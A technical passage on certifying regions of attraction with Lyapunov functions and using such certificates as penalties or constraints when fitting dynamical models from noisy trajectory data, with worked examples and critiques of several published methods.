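with x and y now the two state variables. The linear part is A = [0, −1; 1, −1]. Writing Q = [a, b; b, d], the Lyapunov equation becomes 2b = −1, d − a − b = 0 and −2b − 2d = −1. Hence b = −0.5, d = 1, a = 1.5 and

V = 1.5x² − xy + y².

Differentiating along the full nonlinear equations gives

V̇ = −(x² + y²) + (2y − x)x²y.

The second term comes from the nonlinearity and can be positive. If r is the distance from the origin, then |2y − x| is at most √5 r, |xy| is at most r²/2 and |x| is at most r, so the term is at most (√5/2)r⁴. V̇ is therefore negative for r below about 0.946. To get a region of attraction, we need a sublevel set of V inside this disc. The smallest eigenvalue of Q is 0.691, so V is at least 0.691r², and the set where V is below 0.691 × 0.946² ≈ 0.618 fits in the disc.

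This answer is very cautious. The certified ellipse has an area of 1.74, while the true region, found by numerically integrating the loop, has an area of about 13.8. Most of the loss comes from the crude bound rather than from V. IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Expert* (2010) uses the same V but finds the largest level by sum-of-squares optimisation, which raises the level to 2.3. This method proves an inequality between polynomials by writing their difference as a sum of squares.

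| What is known about the nonlinear term | Certified level of V | Share of the true region | Furthest reach along x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that its size is at most 0.4r³ | 0.477 | 10% | 0.62 |
| Its formula, with the crude bound above | 0.618 | 13% | 0.70 |
| Its formula, with the best level for this V | 2.3 | 47% | 1.36 |
| (True region) | – | 100% | 2.01 |

The first row is the relevant one for an unknown plant. The Lyapunov equation needs only A, but the level c depends on what the linear model leaves out. Suppose all the engineer knows about the remainder is that its length is at most 0.4r³. The gradient of V is at most 3.618r long, so the remainder adds at most 1.447r⁴ to V̇. V̇ is therefore negative for 0 < r² < 0.691, which gives a level of 0.477, not much worse than the crude bound when the formula is known. Errors in A also matter. With no remainder, this V still decreases if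 A is wrong by a matrix of norm up to 0.276, which is a fair margin for a matrix whose entries have size 1.

Replacing I with other positive definite matrices gives other ellipses. Of the three tried in the magazine, each reached further than the other two in some direction. If several are valid for the plant, a fit can use all of them, each on its own set. More flexible functions cover more of the region. A polynomial V of degree 6 covered almost all of it, and in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) a neural network covered more than a polynomial of that degree for a stiffer version of the oscillator. *LyZNet* (2024), the software behind that comparison, gives a similar result for a model of two electrical generators. All of these calculations require the true equations.

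A detailed V from a wrong model can be worse than a simple V. Richards and colleagues computed a degree-6 polynomial V for their inverted pendulum with a method that could not represent the motor's torque limit. This V certified only a small region for the pendulum with the limit.

### Growing the region by experiment

If the plant is available for experiments, the engineer can start it from chosen states and see whether it returns to equilibrium. Mehrjou and colleagues build their method on such experiments, following an earlier algorithm by Richards and colleagues. They set V = vᵀv, the sum of the squared outputs of a neural network v, so V is never negative. For V to be a proper Lyapunov function, v must also be zero at the equilibrium and nowhere else. Richards and colleagues ensure this by restricting the network's layers. For known equations, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) use a simpler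 method in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*. They subtract the network's value at the equilibrium before squaring, then add a positive definite quadratic.

The method of Mehrjou and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Train the network so that V approximates a quadratic xᵀQx on a small ball around the equilibrium, with Q = I if nothing better is known. Without this step, the final region could come out much too small. Then search for the largest c such that V decreases at every grid point with V < c.
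2. Multiply the level by 3. The states with V between c and 3c form the gap.
3. Draw starting states at random from the gap and run the plant from each. If the trajectory enters the set V < c within 50 time steps of 0.01, label the start stable. Otherwise label it unstable.
4. Retrain the network, with c held at 1, so that the stable starts fall inside the level set and the unstable ones outside.
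5. Search along c again and lower it if necessary, until V falls between every two successive observed states inside the set.
6. Return to step 2. Stop when every start in the gap is unstable or, in the version that also learns the dynamics, when the gap's volume is less than a tenth of the volume of the first certified set.

With sⱼ = +1 for a stable start xⱼ and −1 for an unstable one, the loss in step 4 is

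Σⱼ sⱼ(V(xⱼ) − c) + w Σ [V(xⱼ,ₖ₊₁) − V(xⱼ,ₖ)],

where the second sum runs over the successive states of the stable trajectories and w is a weight. The first term lowers V at stable starts and raises it at unstable ones. The second is meant to make V fall along trajectories, but it is weaker than it looks. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves only V at the end of each trajectory minus V at its start. V could rise and fall on the way at no cost. Richards and colleagues penalise each rise separately instead, and they stop pushing a state once it is on the correct side of the boundary. In the method of Mehrjou and colleagues, the search in step 5 has to catch what the loss misses.

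Measurement noise makes the test in step 5 meaningless on raw readings, so it needs smoothed trajectories or a simulator. At (1, 0) on the Van der Pol system, the quadratic V above falls by about 0.01 in one time step. Position noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the value in their simulations, changes the difference between two successive readings of V by about 0.22.

The default Q = I in step 1 is also a poor choice for this benchmark. The derivative of V = x² + y² is 2(x² − 1)y², which is zero along the x-axis, so even the true system fails the strict test there. Using the Q from a rough linear model avoids this problem.

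The volume-based stopping rule requires the network's V to change shape a great deal. If V were quadratic in two variables, tripling c would triple the area, so the gap between the two level sets would always be twice as large as the current estimate. The gap can shrink only if V becomes very steep just outside the estimated region. Mehrjou and colleagues used a fixed ten rounds in their experiments.

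### Where the next trajectories start

The trajectories from step 3 also provide data for learning f̂. Uniform sampling over a rectangle would place some samples at states from which the plant never returns, where the model doesn't need to be accurate. Trajectories that start deep inside the region add little, because they cover much the same states near the equilibrium. Trajectories that start in the gap provide velocities from a ring that the earlier data did not reach, and this ring moves outwards as the estimate grows.

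Each run can stop once the trajectory enters the previous estimate, because earlier runs have already covered the region inside it. To keep the model accurate in that region, each update of f̂ uses 70% new trajectories and 30% old ones. In simulation, choosing starting points this way reduced the model's error even without a stability penalty.

### The risk of the labelling experiments

Mehrjou and colleagues describe the method as safe because the trajectories start inside the region of attraction and are "guaranteed to remain stable". But in step 3 they draw starting points from outside the current estimate of that region, and some of the resulting trajectories do not return and are labelled "unstable". They concede in the appendix that a starting point near the boundary may fall outside the true region. They also recommend choosing the growth factor so that stable and unstable labels are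 almost balanced, which would mean about half the trajectories fail to return.

In the Van der Pol example, suppose the estimate has reached the ellipse V < 2.3, which lies entirely inside the true region of attraction. Tripling the level gives an ellipse with an area of 19.4, but the true region has an area of only 13.8. At least 43% of the area between the two ellipses therefore lies outside the true region, and every trajectory that starts there diverges.

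Some of the labels are also wrong. Near the origin, this V cannot fall by more than a factor of 2.06 in 50 steps of 0.01 (half a unit of time). A starting point with V between 2.06c and 3c therefore cannot reach the set V < c in time, so it counts as unstable even though it converges. Such points make up 47% of the gap. About 200 steps would be enough to label them all correctly. This error is conservative because it makes the estimate too small. The opposite error is more serious. If the current set already extends beyond the true region, a diverging trajectory may pass through it and count as stable.

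This rules the method out on an aircraft, though not in a simulation or on a laboratory rig where someone can cut the power. Richards and colleagues hold that one must certify a state before exploring it, and they run the gap states forward in a simulator. But an engineer with a trustworthy simulator hardly needs to learn the dynamics from a few recordings. Richards and colleagues also suggest combining their V with a statistical model of the plant that has error bounds, and certifying only states where V would decrease even in the worst case within those bounds. The plant then never has to start from an uncertified state, but the certified region grows only as fast as the bounds tighten.

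### The cost of a grid

The first search for c needs the velocity at every grid point in the candidate set. Mehrjou and colleagues divide each axis into 100 intervals, which gives 10,201 points in the plane. A simulator can easily compute the velocity at each point, but on a real plant each would require a separate short experiment. Their main comparison was limited to 100 trajectories in total.

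With four state variables, the same grid has about 100 million points, and with six it has about a trillion. At a microsecond per point, a single pass over six dimensions takes 12 days. Checking the grid points also doesn't establish that the condition holds between them unless there is a bound on how fast V̇ can vary. Richards and colleagues use such a bound and require V to fall by a margin proportional to the grid spacing, so on a coarse grid the margin is too large for V to meet near the equilibrium.

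Sampling the gap also gets harder with more states. For a quadratic V with ten state variables, tripling the level multiplies the enclosed volume by 3⁵ = 243, and we can learn very little about so large a gap from a handful of starting points. Sum-of-squares methods need no grid, but according to the magazine, their practical limit is eight to ten states. Only the quadratic V from a linear model still takes little computation, with 55 coefficients for ten states.

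### Functions learned from trajectories alone

Some methods look for V in existing recordings and need neither a linear model nor chosen starts. Many rely on Zubov's equation,

∇V(x)·f(x) = −h(x)(1 − V(x)),

where h is any suitable function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. The solution is zero at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, so it describes the whole region. For the earlier example ẋ = −x + x³, take h = 2x². Then V = x² solves the equation, because both sides equal −2x²(1 − x²), and V reaches 1 at x = ±1, the true edge.

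The field f appears only through its value at x, so one can replace it with a measured velocity. Koike and Qian (2025), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Characterizing System Stability*, do this for a quadratic V = xᵀPx. With h = ‖x‖², each recorded pair of state and velocity contributes the residual

2xᵀPẋ + ‖x‖²(1 − xᵀPx).

The residual is linear in the entries of P, so minimising the sum of its squares over positive definite P is a convex problem. Near the equilibrium, V is much smaller than 1, and the equation reduces to the Lyapunov equation. The method then amounts to the linear route without estimating A separately. A small average residual does not prove that V decreases everywhere, so Koike and Qian choose the level afterwards by random sampling.

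Neural networks can follow the shape of the region more closely, but they need much more data than a few recordings provide. For the reversed Van der Pol system, *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) reports a purely data-driven network trained on 90,000 samples. *Learning Regions of Attraction in Unknown Dynamical Systems via Zubov-Koopman Lifting* (2023) also treats the plant as unknown, and its comparison on the same system includes a test with 10,000 starting points.

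Giesl and colleagues take a more direct approach, fitting the vector field to noisy velocities and then computing V from the fitted field. They prove that V̇ comes arbitrarily close to its intended value as the data become dense, except in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where the intended value approaches zero and even a small error can change the sign of V̇. For planar systems, the theorem requires the vector field to have at least nine continuous derivatives.

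Mehrjou and colleagues object that errors in the fitted field carry over into V. A more basic problem for regularisation is that if V comes from f̂, then f̂ already satisfies the decrease condition wherever the calculation succeeded. Penalising violations there changes nothing, and the penalty can even make errors in f̂ harder to correct. Fitting V directly to the same trajectories is only slightly better, because it adds no new observations, only the assumption that a function which decreases along the recordings also decreases between them. Energy arguments, separate experiments near the equilibrium and labelled starts all add information that the fitted trajectories lack.

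### Functions valid for every plant that fits the data

One can also ask for a V that decreases for every vector field compatible with the recordings. The recordings alone allow almost any velocity between the measured states, so f must be limited in some way. *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data* (Tacchi, Lian and Jones, 2024) assumes a known Lipschitz constant M, meaning the velocities at two states differ by at most M times the distance between the states.

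In one dimension, a single measurement can prove that V decreases over an interval. Take ẋ = −x + x³ again, with M = 1.5, which is valid for |x| up to 0.91. The velocity at x = 0.5 is −0.375. At a distance d from that point, the velocity can differ from this value by at most 1.5d, so it is negative for every compatible plant as long as d is below 0.25. All such plants therefore move towards the origin from any state between 0.25 and 0.75, and V = x² decreases there.

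A measured velocity vᵢ at xᵢ rules out zero velocity inside the ball of radius ‖vᵢ‖/M around xᵢ. Tacchi and colleagues prove that these balls must cover the whole region under study. At an uncovered state, the data allow zero velocity, and no V can decrease where the velocity is zero. The balls shrink with the velocities towards the equilibrium, so no finite number of them can reach it. The method therefore needs a small region around the equilibrium that the engineer already knows to be safe, for instance from a linear model.

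To find V, they divide the rest of the state space into triangles and make V linear on each, with matching values along shared edges. Conditions at the corners then suffice for the whole triangle, and the search for V becomes a convex problem even though f is nonlinear and unknown. Their first example used 200 samples in a square of side 2 and started from a known square of side 0.2. They first certified a square of side 0.8, then most of the full square. Their second example, a variant of the Van der Pol oscillator, used 400 samples in a square of side 1. In both cases, a check against the true equations showed that the learned V decreased throughout the certified region.

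These examples used exact velocities. The method can also handle errors with a known bound, but the balls become smaller. If the velocity at x = 0.5 may be wrong by up to 0.1, the measurement covers a distance of 0.18 instead of 0.25. Gaussian noise has no such bound, so the guarantee would hold only with some probability. The guarantee is also false if M is too small, while increasing M too far shrinks the balls until they no longer cover the region.

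Such a V adds nothing as a regulariser when the model already passes through the data and respects the constant M, because every such model satisfies the decrease condition. The certificate is useful when the learning method cannot easily enforce M, or when noise keeps the model from matching the data exactly.

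## Fitting the model with the certificate as a penalty

Once the engineer has a function V and a sublevel set on which it decreases, fitting the model is a regression with one extra term. The regression requires velocities, which the sensors do not measure, so the engineer has to estimate them from the noisy readings. The extra term penalises a model whose predicted velocities do not make V decrease.

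### Estimating velocities from noisy positions

Mehrjou and colleagues use noise of 0.05 and an interval of 0.01 between readings, so subtracting successive readings gives velocities with an error of √2 × 0.05/0.01 ≈ 7.1. Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods*, call finite differences "one of the worst choices for real data". *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) uses centred differences, which compare the readings before and after a given instant. These span two intervals, which halves the error to about 3.5, but that is still far too large if the true velocities are around 1.

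Using more readings reduces the error quickly. The slope of a straight line through 20 successive readings has an error of 0.19, and through 50 readings the error is 0.05. However, a longer window also adds bias where the motion curves. If the acceleration is constant, the slope of the line equals the velocity in the middle of the window, so with an acceleration of 1 and 50 readings, it is wrong by about 0.25 at either end. This bias affects short recordings most, because a large part of each one is close to an end.

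Mehrjou and colleagues fit a curve to the whole trajectory instead, one state variable at a time. The curve is a sum of Gaussian bumps centred at the reading times tₖ:

x̂(t) = Σₖ aₖ k(t, tₖ), with k(t, t′) = exp(−(t − t′)²/h²).

The width h determines how quickly the curve can bend. The coefficients aₖ minimise

Σₖ wₖ(x̂(tₖ) − x̃ₖ)² + ρ‖x̂‖²,

where x̃ₖ is the reading at time tₖ, wₖ is the length of time that the reading represents, and ρ is the smoothing weight. The norm ‖x̂‖² is aᵀKa, where K is the matrix of the values k(tᵢ, tⱼ), and it is large for curves that wiggle. The minimum comes from a single linear system, (K + ρW⁻¹)a = x̃, with the weights wₖ on the diagonal of W. Differentiating the bumps then gives the velocity at any time without subtracting readings:

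dx̂/dt = −(2/h²) Σₖ aₖ(t − tₖ) k(t, tₖ).

They used a width of about 0.07 and a smoothing weight of 0.2, and they recommend choosing such settings by five-fold cross-validation. This method leaves out a fifth of the readings at a time and tests how well a curve fitted to the rest predicts them.

The effect of the value 0.2 depends on the scale of the weights wₖ. For a long recording with readings 0.01 apart, if every wₖ is 1, these settings reproduce a constant signal to within 2% and reduce the velocity error from 7.1 to about 0.6. If every wₖ is instead 0.01, the interval between readings, the velocity error from noise falls to about 0.08, but a constant signal of 1 comes out as 0.38 because the norm pulls the whole curve towards zero. The norm also shrinks slow velocities by the same factor. Anyone who reuses published settings should therefore plot the smoothed curves over the readings.

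The choice of smoother seems to matter less. Komarov and colleagues found that sophisticated methods tend to perform similarly on noisy data when no model of the system is available. They tune each method by balancing closeness to the readings against smoothness, so they do not need to know the true derivative.

### Matching velocities or matching trajectories

Gradient matching fits f̂ to the smoothed curves by minimising

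L_data = Σⱼ Σₜ ‖dx̂ⱼ/dt − f̂(x̂ⱼ(t))‖²,

where j runs over the trajectories and t over the sampling times. The model is never simulated, and the order of the points makes no difference. For a model that is linear in its coefficients, such as a polynomial, this is ordinary least squares. Farenga and Manzoni (2026), in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, trace the idea back to work on system identification in the 1970s and 1980s. They also cite a 2008 analysis by Brunel, which established that such estimates converge to the truth as data accumulate if regression splines do the smoothing.

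The alternative is to simulate the model from each recorded starting state and compare the simulated positions with the readings. This needs no derivatives, so the noise stays at 0.05. It also directly tests the model's intended use, since *Control-Oriented System Identification* points out that simulation errors reflect behaviour over a whole time horizon. But the optimisation is much harder. For the model ẋ = −θx starting at 1, the position at time 10 is e^(−10θ), and its derivative with respect to θ is −10e^(−10θ). The size of this derivative is about 220,000 at θ = −1 and about 0.0005 at θ = 1. An optimiser therefore takes steps that are far too large if it starts with an unstable model, and very small steps if it starts with a very stable one.

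Farenga and Manzoni show that this problem grows exponentially with the length of the simulation. In their experiments on three systems of differential equations, matching velocities reduced the trajectory error on test data by up to a factor of ten compared with training by simulation. Models trained by simulation were also accurate only with the time step used in training, because they had learned to compensate for its numerical errors. However, their velocity matching uses finite differences between successive readings, so with noise of 0.05 it would need smoothed trajectories too.

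One intermediate option is to simulate only short segments, which limits the growth of the derivatives. Another, which Farenga and Manzoni also describe, is generalised smoothing. It fits the curves and the vector field together, so the model can still correct a badly smoothed curve. This is attractive with few short trajectories, but it is less simple than two separate regressions.

All of these losses depend on f̂ only near the recorded trajectories. Farenga and Manzoni plotted the velocity error over the plane for two of their systems and found that it was lowest along the training trajectories and grew away from them. Their theory predicts this, since the velocity loss determines the field only where there are data. A better data term does not fix the error away from the trajectories, so the certificate has to constrain f̂ there.

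### The penalty

Mehrjou and colleagues add the rate of change of V, according to the model, to the loss:

L = L_data + λ Σ ∇V(z)·f̂(z),

where z runs over states in the current sublevel set. Nobody has to measure anything at z. The engineer already has V, and f̂ is the model under construction, so both are available at any state. This is where the term adds information, because the penalty points can lie in parts of the sublevel set that no recorded trajectory visited.

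Physics-informed neural networks also apply penalties at freely chosen points, in their case for violating a known differential equation. Komarov and colleagues give the example of a damped spring, whose trajectory such a network can determine from a handful of noisy positions. A certificate constrains the model less than a known equation does, because it supplies only an inequality, which limits one component of the velocity from one side at each penalty point.

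A more common choice is the hinge,

λ Σ max(0, ∇V(z)·f̂(z) + αV(z)),

which is zero wherever the model satisfies the decrease condition and grows in proportion to the violation elsewhere. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) uses the same expression for the opposite purpose. There the velocities come from 1,000 pendulum trajectories with 400 points each, and the training adjusts V until it decreases along them. To fit a model instead, one keeps V fixed and adjusts f̂.

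The linear term and the hinge push a badly unstable model in the same direction. Once the model is stable, the hinge stops falling, whereas the linear term keeps falling as the model moves faster towards the equilibrium.

### A worked example

Take a plant with one state variable and the true equation ẋ = −x. The model is ẋ = −θx, so the correct value is θ = 1. Three smoothed readings are available:

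| State x | Estimated velocity y | True velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Without a penalty, the loss is Σ(yᵢ + θxᵢ)². Setting its derivative to zero gives

θ₀ = −Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = −0.02/0.14 = −0.143.

The model is unstable, and its state doubles about every 4.9 time units. Ridge regression cannot make it stable, because with a penalty μθ² the estimate becomes −0.02/(0.14 + μ), which is negative for every positive μ.

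Now let V = x² and place penalty points at ±0.5 and ±1, well outside the range of the data. The model's rate of change of V at a point z is 2z × (−θz) = −2θz². The squares of the four points add up to 2.5, so the linear term is −5λθ. Setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives

θ = θ₀ + λ Σz² / Σxᵢ² = −0.143 + 17.86λ.

For the hinge, each point contributes z² max(0, α − 2θ). While θ is below α/2, this penalty has the same slope as the linear term, so it moves the estimate by the same amount. The penalty reaches zero at α/2, and the estimate moves no further. If the data alone give an estimate above α/2, the hinge has no effect. The table shows the results for α = 1.

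| Estimate from the data alone | λ | With the linear term | With the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.143 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| −0.143 | 0.1 | 1.643 | 0.5 |
| −0.143 | 1 | 17.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 (exact) | 0.01 | 1.179 | 1 |
| 1 (exact) | 0.1 | 2.786 | 1 |

With λ = 0.01, both penalties make the model barely stable. With λ = 0.1, the hinge penalty gives an error of 0.5, compared with 0.64 for the linear penalty. With λ = 1, the linear penalty is useless.

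The rows with exact data show the main fault of the linear term, which is that it favours excess damping whether or not the model violates the certificate. The data alone give the correct θ, and the model satisfies the certificate with a margin, but the linear term still moves θ to 2.786. The resulting model returns to rest almost three times as fast as the plant, so an engineer who relied on it would expect disturbances to fade much sooner than they do.

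A more flexible model makes matters worse. Add a second coefficient φ, so that

f̂(x) = −θx + φx(x − 0.1)(x − 0.2)(x − 0.3).

The new term is zero at all three measured states, so the data do not constrain φ. Over the four penalty points, ∇V·f̂ sums to −5θ − 2.58φ, which falls without bound as φ grows, so the loss has no minimum. A large φ also makes the model unstable in places. With φ = 10, the new term adds a velocity of 5.0 away from the origin at x = 1, but the sum still falls because the term adds 17.2 towards the origin at x = −1. With the hinge, a decrease at one state cannot offset an increase at another. For λ = 0.1 and α = 1, the hinge gives θ = 0.5 and φ = 0.

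The hinge brings the model only to the edge of what the certificate permits. It reduces the error in θ from 1.143 to 0.5, and no value of λ reduces it further. Squaring the hinge makes the loss smoother, which helps some optimisers, but the model then does not reach the edge. In the one-coefficient example with λ = 0.1, the squared hinge gives θ = 0.41.

### Choosing λ

Mehrjou and colleagues set λ = 0.1, following their rule that the data term and the penalty should have the same order of magnitude. They regard λ as a measure of how far one trusts the current V. Multiplying or dividing λ by ten made no significant difference to their results, but in the scalar example the same range moves the linear estimate from 0.036 to 17.7. One possible explanation is that their training, which used gradient descent with a small learning rate of 0.001, stopped well before the linear term took full effect.

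Choosing λ to make the error and penalty terms equal works poorly for a hinge penalty. At the unpenalised fit of the example, the squared errors sum to 0.057 and the hinge terms to 3.21, so the rule gives λ = 0.018. Fitting with this λ gives θ = 0.17, a stable model that still violates the required decay rate. Once the model satisfies the condition, the hinge is zero, and no λ can make the two terms equal.

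It is better to raise λ until the violations at the penalty points disappear. In the example this happens at λ = 0.036, and any larger value gives the same θ = 0.5. The same holds for the velocity at a single state in a very flexible model. If y is the measured velocity there, the hinge moves the estimate from y in the direction of −∇V by at most (λ/2)‖∇V‖, and stops at the boundary of the permitted half-space. A large enough λ therefore projects y exactly onto the half-space. The linear term always moves the estimate by the full (λ/2)‖∇V‖.

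A very large λ makes the penalty steep, and gradient descent becomes erratic when a steep penalty switches on and off. It therefore helps to fit the data first and then increase λ gradually. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* likewise trains its network on the trajectories alone before adding the Lyapunov function. A moderate λ also allows strong data to outweigh a slightly wrong certificate. If the error on the data rises sharply as the violations disappear, the data and the certificate are probably inconsistent.

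A published value of λ does not carry over to another problem unless the following details match.

- The scale of V. The functions V and 10V have the same sublevel sets, but the penalty is ten times as large with 10V.
- The number of penalty points. With 40 points instead of 4 in the example, spread in the same way, the linear term at λ = 0.1 would shift θ by 17.9 instead of 1.79.
- The number of data points. A hundred times as many readings of the same kind would reduce that shift from 1.79 to 0.018. Evaluating the smoothed curves at more instants has the same effect on the loss, although it adds no information.

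Averaging both terms instead of summing them removes the dependence on the number of points, but with the linear term the bias then stays the same no matter how much data is added. With the hinge and a correct certificate, the bias disappears once fitting the data alone gives a model that satisfies the condition.

One can also choose λ by cross-validation, leaving out whole trajectories rather than single readings because neighbouring readings are nearly identical. But held-out trajectories test the model only in the regions that trajectories pass through, and the penalty acts mostly outside those regions.

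### Choosing the decay rate and the penalty points

The decay rate α should be one that the plant certainly achieves. For the plant ẋ = −x with V = x², the true rate is 2. A hinge with α = 2 and a large λ would give exactly θ = 1, but α = 3 would push even a correct estimate up to 1.5. Setting α = 0 is not a safe default either, because the estimate would then stop at θ = 0, a model in which the state never changes. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* uses α = 0.01, which excludes such a model but requires V to fall by only 1% per time unit.

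The largest correct α depends on both V and the plant. For the reversed Van der Pol oscillator with V = 1.5x² − xy + y², the linear part of the dynamics makes V fall at the rate x² + y². Since V is at most 1.809(x² + y²), the condition holds near the origin only for α up to 0.55, and the true plant violates it at α = 1.

Near the edge of the region of attraction, even a small required decay rate α can be too large. For ẋ = −x + x³ and V = x², the condition with α = 1 holds only for |x| up to 0.71, and with α = 0.2 only up to 0.95, although the region of attraction extends to 1. The problem is general. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* explains that trajectories form the boundary of the region, so if the boundary is also a level set of V, V cannot decrease there. The engineer can keep the penalty points well inside the region or let the required rate shrink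 to zero towards the edge, as in Zubov's equation.

All penalty points must lie in the sublevel set where there is evidence that V decreases along the plant's trajectories. At x = 1.2 the plant ẋ = −x + x³ moves outwards at a speed of 0.53, and a penalty point there would push the model to move inwards. Within the set, the points should cover the parts without data. Random points take little computation because each one requires only an evaluation of V and f̂. Drawing a fresh batch at every optimisation step avoids the grid of a systematic search, which would use a trillion points for a model with six state variables.

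The form of the penalty also affects which states count most. In the scalar example, the points at ±1 contribute 80% of the penalty and those at ±0.5 contribute 20%, because the violation is proportional to z². Dividing each hinge term by ‖∇V(z)‖ turns it into the distance from the model's velocity to the permitted half-space. The penalty then has the units of a velocity and no longer depends on the scale of V. Because the gradient vanishes at the equilibrium, the penalty must leave out a small neighbourhood around it, so the form of the model has to ensure that f̂(0) = 0.

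The penalty does not guarantee stability, whichever points are chosen. *Control-Oriented System Identification* describes such soft constraints as easy to add to large models, but notes that they only encourage the desired property, which must be verified after training.

### Keeping V fixed or updating it

If V is fixed and the model is linear in its coefficients, fitting the model with a hinge penalty is a convex problem. Adding one auxiliary variable per penalty point turns this into a quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve to the global minimum. With a neural network the problem is no longer convex, but because V is fixed, the stability condition still doesn't change during training.

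In each round of their region-growing algorithm, Mehrjou and colleagues fit f̂ to a mix of new and old trajectories with the current V held fixed, and then improve V from experiments on the plant. The model has no influence on V, so errors in f̂ cannot spread to the certificate. The fit can use a kernel method or a neural network. Their network for f̂ is small, with layers of 8, 8 and 16 units, and the whole procedure took less than 30 minutes on a desktop computer.

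Other methods let the model influence V, which weakens the prior. For example, the model ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ violates the decrease condition for V = x₁² + x₂² wherever x₁ = x₂, so a penalty with this V fixed would change the model. If training can also change V, it may instead reach V = x₁² + 100x₂², which decreases everywhere under the same model, and the penalty disappears without any change to the model. This is reasonable if the engineer knows only that the plant is stable. But if V came from the plant's energy or from separate experiments, changing V discards that knowledge.

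Jena, Li and Xie (2025), in *LILAD*, use such a two-way scheme for plants whose parameters vary, such as a power network that operators reconfigure. They train two transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. One predicts the next state and the other computes V. Both receive a short list of observed transitions from the plant at hand, 128 or 256 of them, and adapt to that plant without further training. The training alternates between two phases:

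1. Hold V fixed and update the model G to minimise the prediction error plus λ max(0, V(G(x)) − βV(x)).
2. Hold G fixed and update V to minimise the same hinge.

This is the decrease condition in discrete time. With β = 0.95, V must fall by at least 5% at every step.

The tests covered five simulated systems, each with five new sets of parameters and four starting states. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted trajectories for LILAD and for a transformer trained the same way but without a Lyapunov function.

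| System | State variables | Without V | LILAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| Five connected microgrids | 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Epidemic in two populations | 8 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Temperature on a surface | 100 | 6.354 | 0.060 |

LILAD was more accurate on four systems and about as accurate on the microgrids, where its root mean squared error was slightly higher (0.012 against 0.009). The differences are uncertain for the small systems. For the pendulum, the error without V had a standard deviation of 0.068 across the twenty trajectories, several times its mean. The difference on the 100-variable system is far too large to be due to chance. On that system, the plain transformer sometimes predicted that the temperature would diverge.

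These results give little evidence about the effect of the penalty alone, because LILAD also scales down any prediction that would violate the decrease condition after training, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Data were not scarce either. Training used between 60 and 120 versions of each system, with at least 100,000 samples per version. Jena and colleagues evaluate the hinge at the training states, so, unlike the penalty of Mehrjou and colleagues, it does not apply in regions without data.

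Their use of β = 0.95 for all five systems also shows why β should be chosen to suit the time step. A factor of β per step of length Δt corresponds to a decay rate of α = −ln(β)/Δt, which is 0.05 for a step of 1 and 5.1 for a step of 0.01. Their average pendulum has a length of 3 and a damping coefficient of 0.5. With a mass of 1, the energy of its small swings takes about 0.9 seconds to fall by 5%. For any shorter step, no V that grows like the square of the distance from equilibrium can meet the condition on the true pendulum, and the penalty pushes the learned model towards more friction than the true pendulum has.

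## Imposing the certificate as a constraint or building it into the model

A hinge penalty with a large enough weight λ removes every violation at the penalty points, so a hard constraint at the same points gives the same model. In the scalar example with α = 1, both give θ = 0.5. With the constraint, the engineer does not have to choose λ, but the model can still violate the decrease condition between the points. Stricter methods rule out these violations, either with a proof that covers the states between the points or with a model that cannot violate the condition at all. Several of these methods also search for V during the fit, and these are simpler if the engineer already has V.

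### How fine a grid has to be

Khosravi and Smith (2021), in *Nonlinear System Identification with Prior Knowledge on the Region of Attraction*, proved that constraints at finitely many states can imply a decrease of V throughout a region. They use V(x) = ½xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all at least 1, and require

zᵀPf̂(z) ≤ −‖z‖²

at every grid point z. The left-hand side is ∇V(z)·f̂(z), so V has to fall at the grid points with a margin. A smooth field changes little over a short distance, so some of the margin is left at nearby states.

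Let L₁ be the largest norm of the model's Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of f̂) anywhere in the region. If a state x lies within a distance s‖z‖ of the grid point z, moving from z to x changes ∇V·f̂ by at most L₁‖P‖(2s + s²)‖z‖². The weaker inequality xᵀPf̂(x) ≤ −ε‖x‖², for a chosen ε between 0 and 1, therefore holds at x as long as

s ≤ √((1 + L₁‖P‖) / (ε + L₁‖P‖)) − 1.

With L₁‖P‖ = 10 and ε = 0.1, s can be at most about 0.044. Each grid point covers a ball whose radius is s times its distance from the equilibrium, so a point at distance 1 covers a radius of 0.044. The balls shrink towards the equilibrium, so no finite grid reaches it. Khosravi and Smith therefore also constrain the linear part of the model at the origin, which covers a ball of radius (1 − ε)/(L₂‖P‖) there, where L₂ is a bound on the second derivatives. With s = 0.044, covering the plane between radii 0.01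 and 1 takes about 5,900 grid points, and each further state variable multiplies that number by very roughly 1/s, or 23.

Their own example falls far short of the bound. The region is a disc of radius 1.5, and the grid has 300 points on 15 rings, with neighbours on a ring 18 degrees apart. A state halfway between two neighbours is 0.157 ring radii from both, so covering the rings alone needs s of about 0.16, and covering the gaps between them needs about 0.19. But the Jacobian of the true field has a norm of about 20 at the origin, and ‖P‖ is at least 1, so s can be at most 0.024 however small ε is. Near the edge of the disc the norm reaches about 49, which lowers the limit to 0.010. The outermost ring has a radius of only 1.2, so 36% of the disc's area lies beyond it. A grid that met the bound would need about 100,000 points. (As printed, the example's equations have an unstable equilibrium,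 with an eigenvalue of +6. One coefficient probably has the wrong sign, and correcting it barely changes these norms.)

In their second example, which has four state variables, they drew 200 random points in a box. Even with the smallest possible values of L₁ and ‖P‖, the balls around these points together have about a third of the box's volume.

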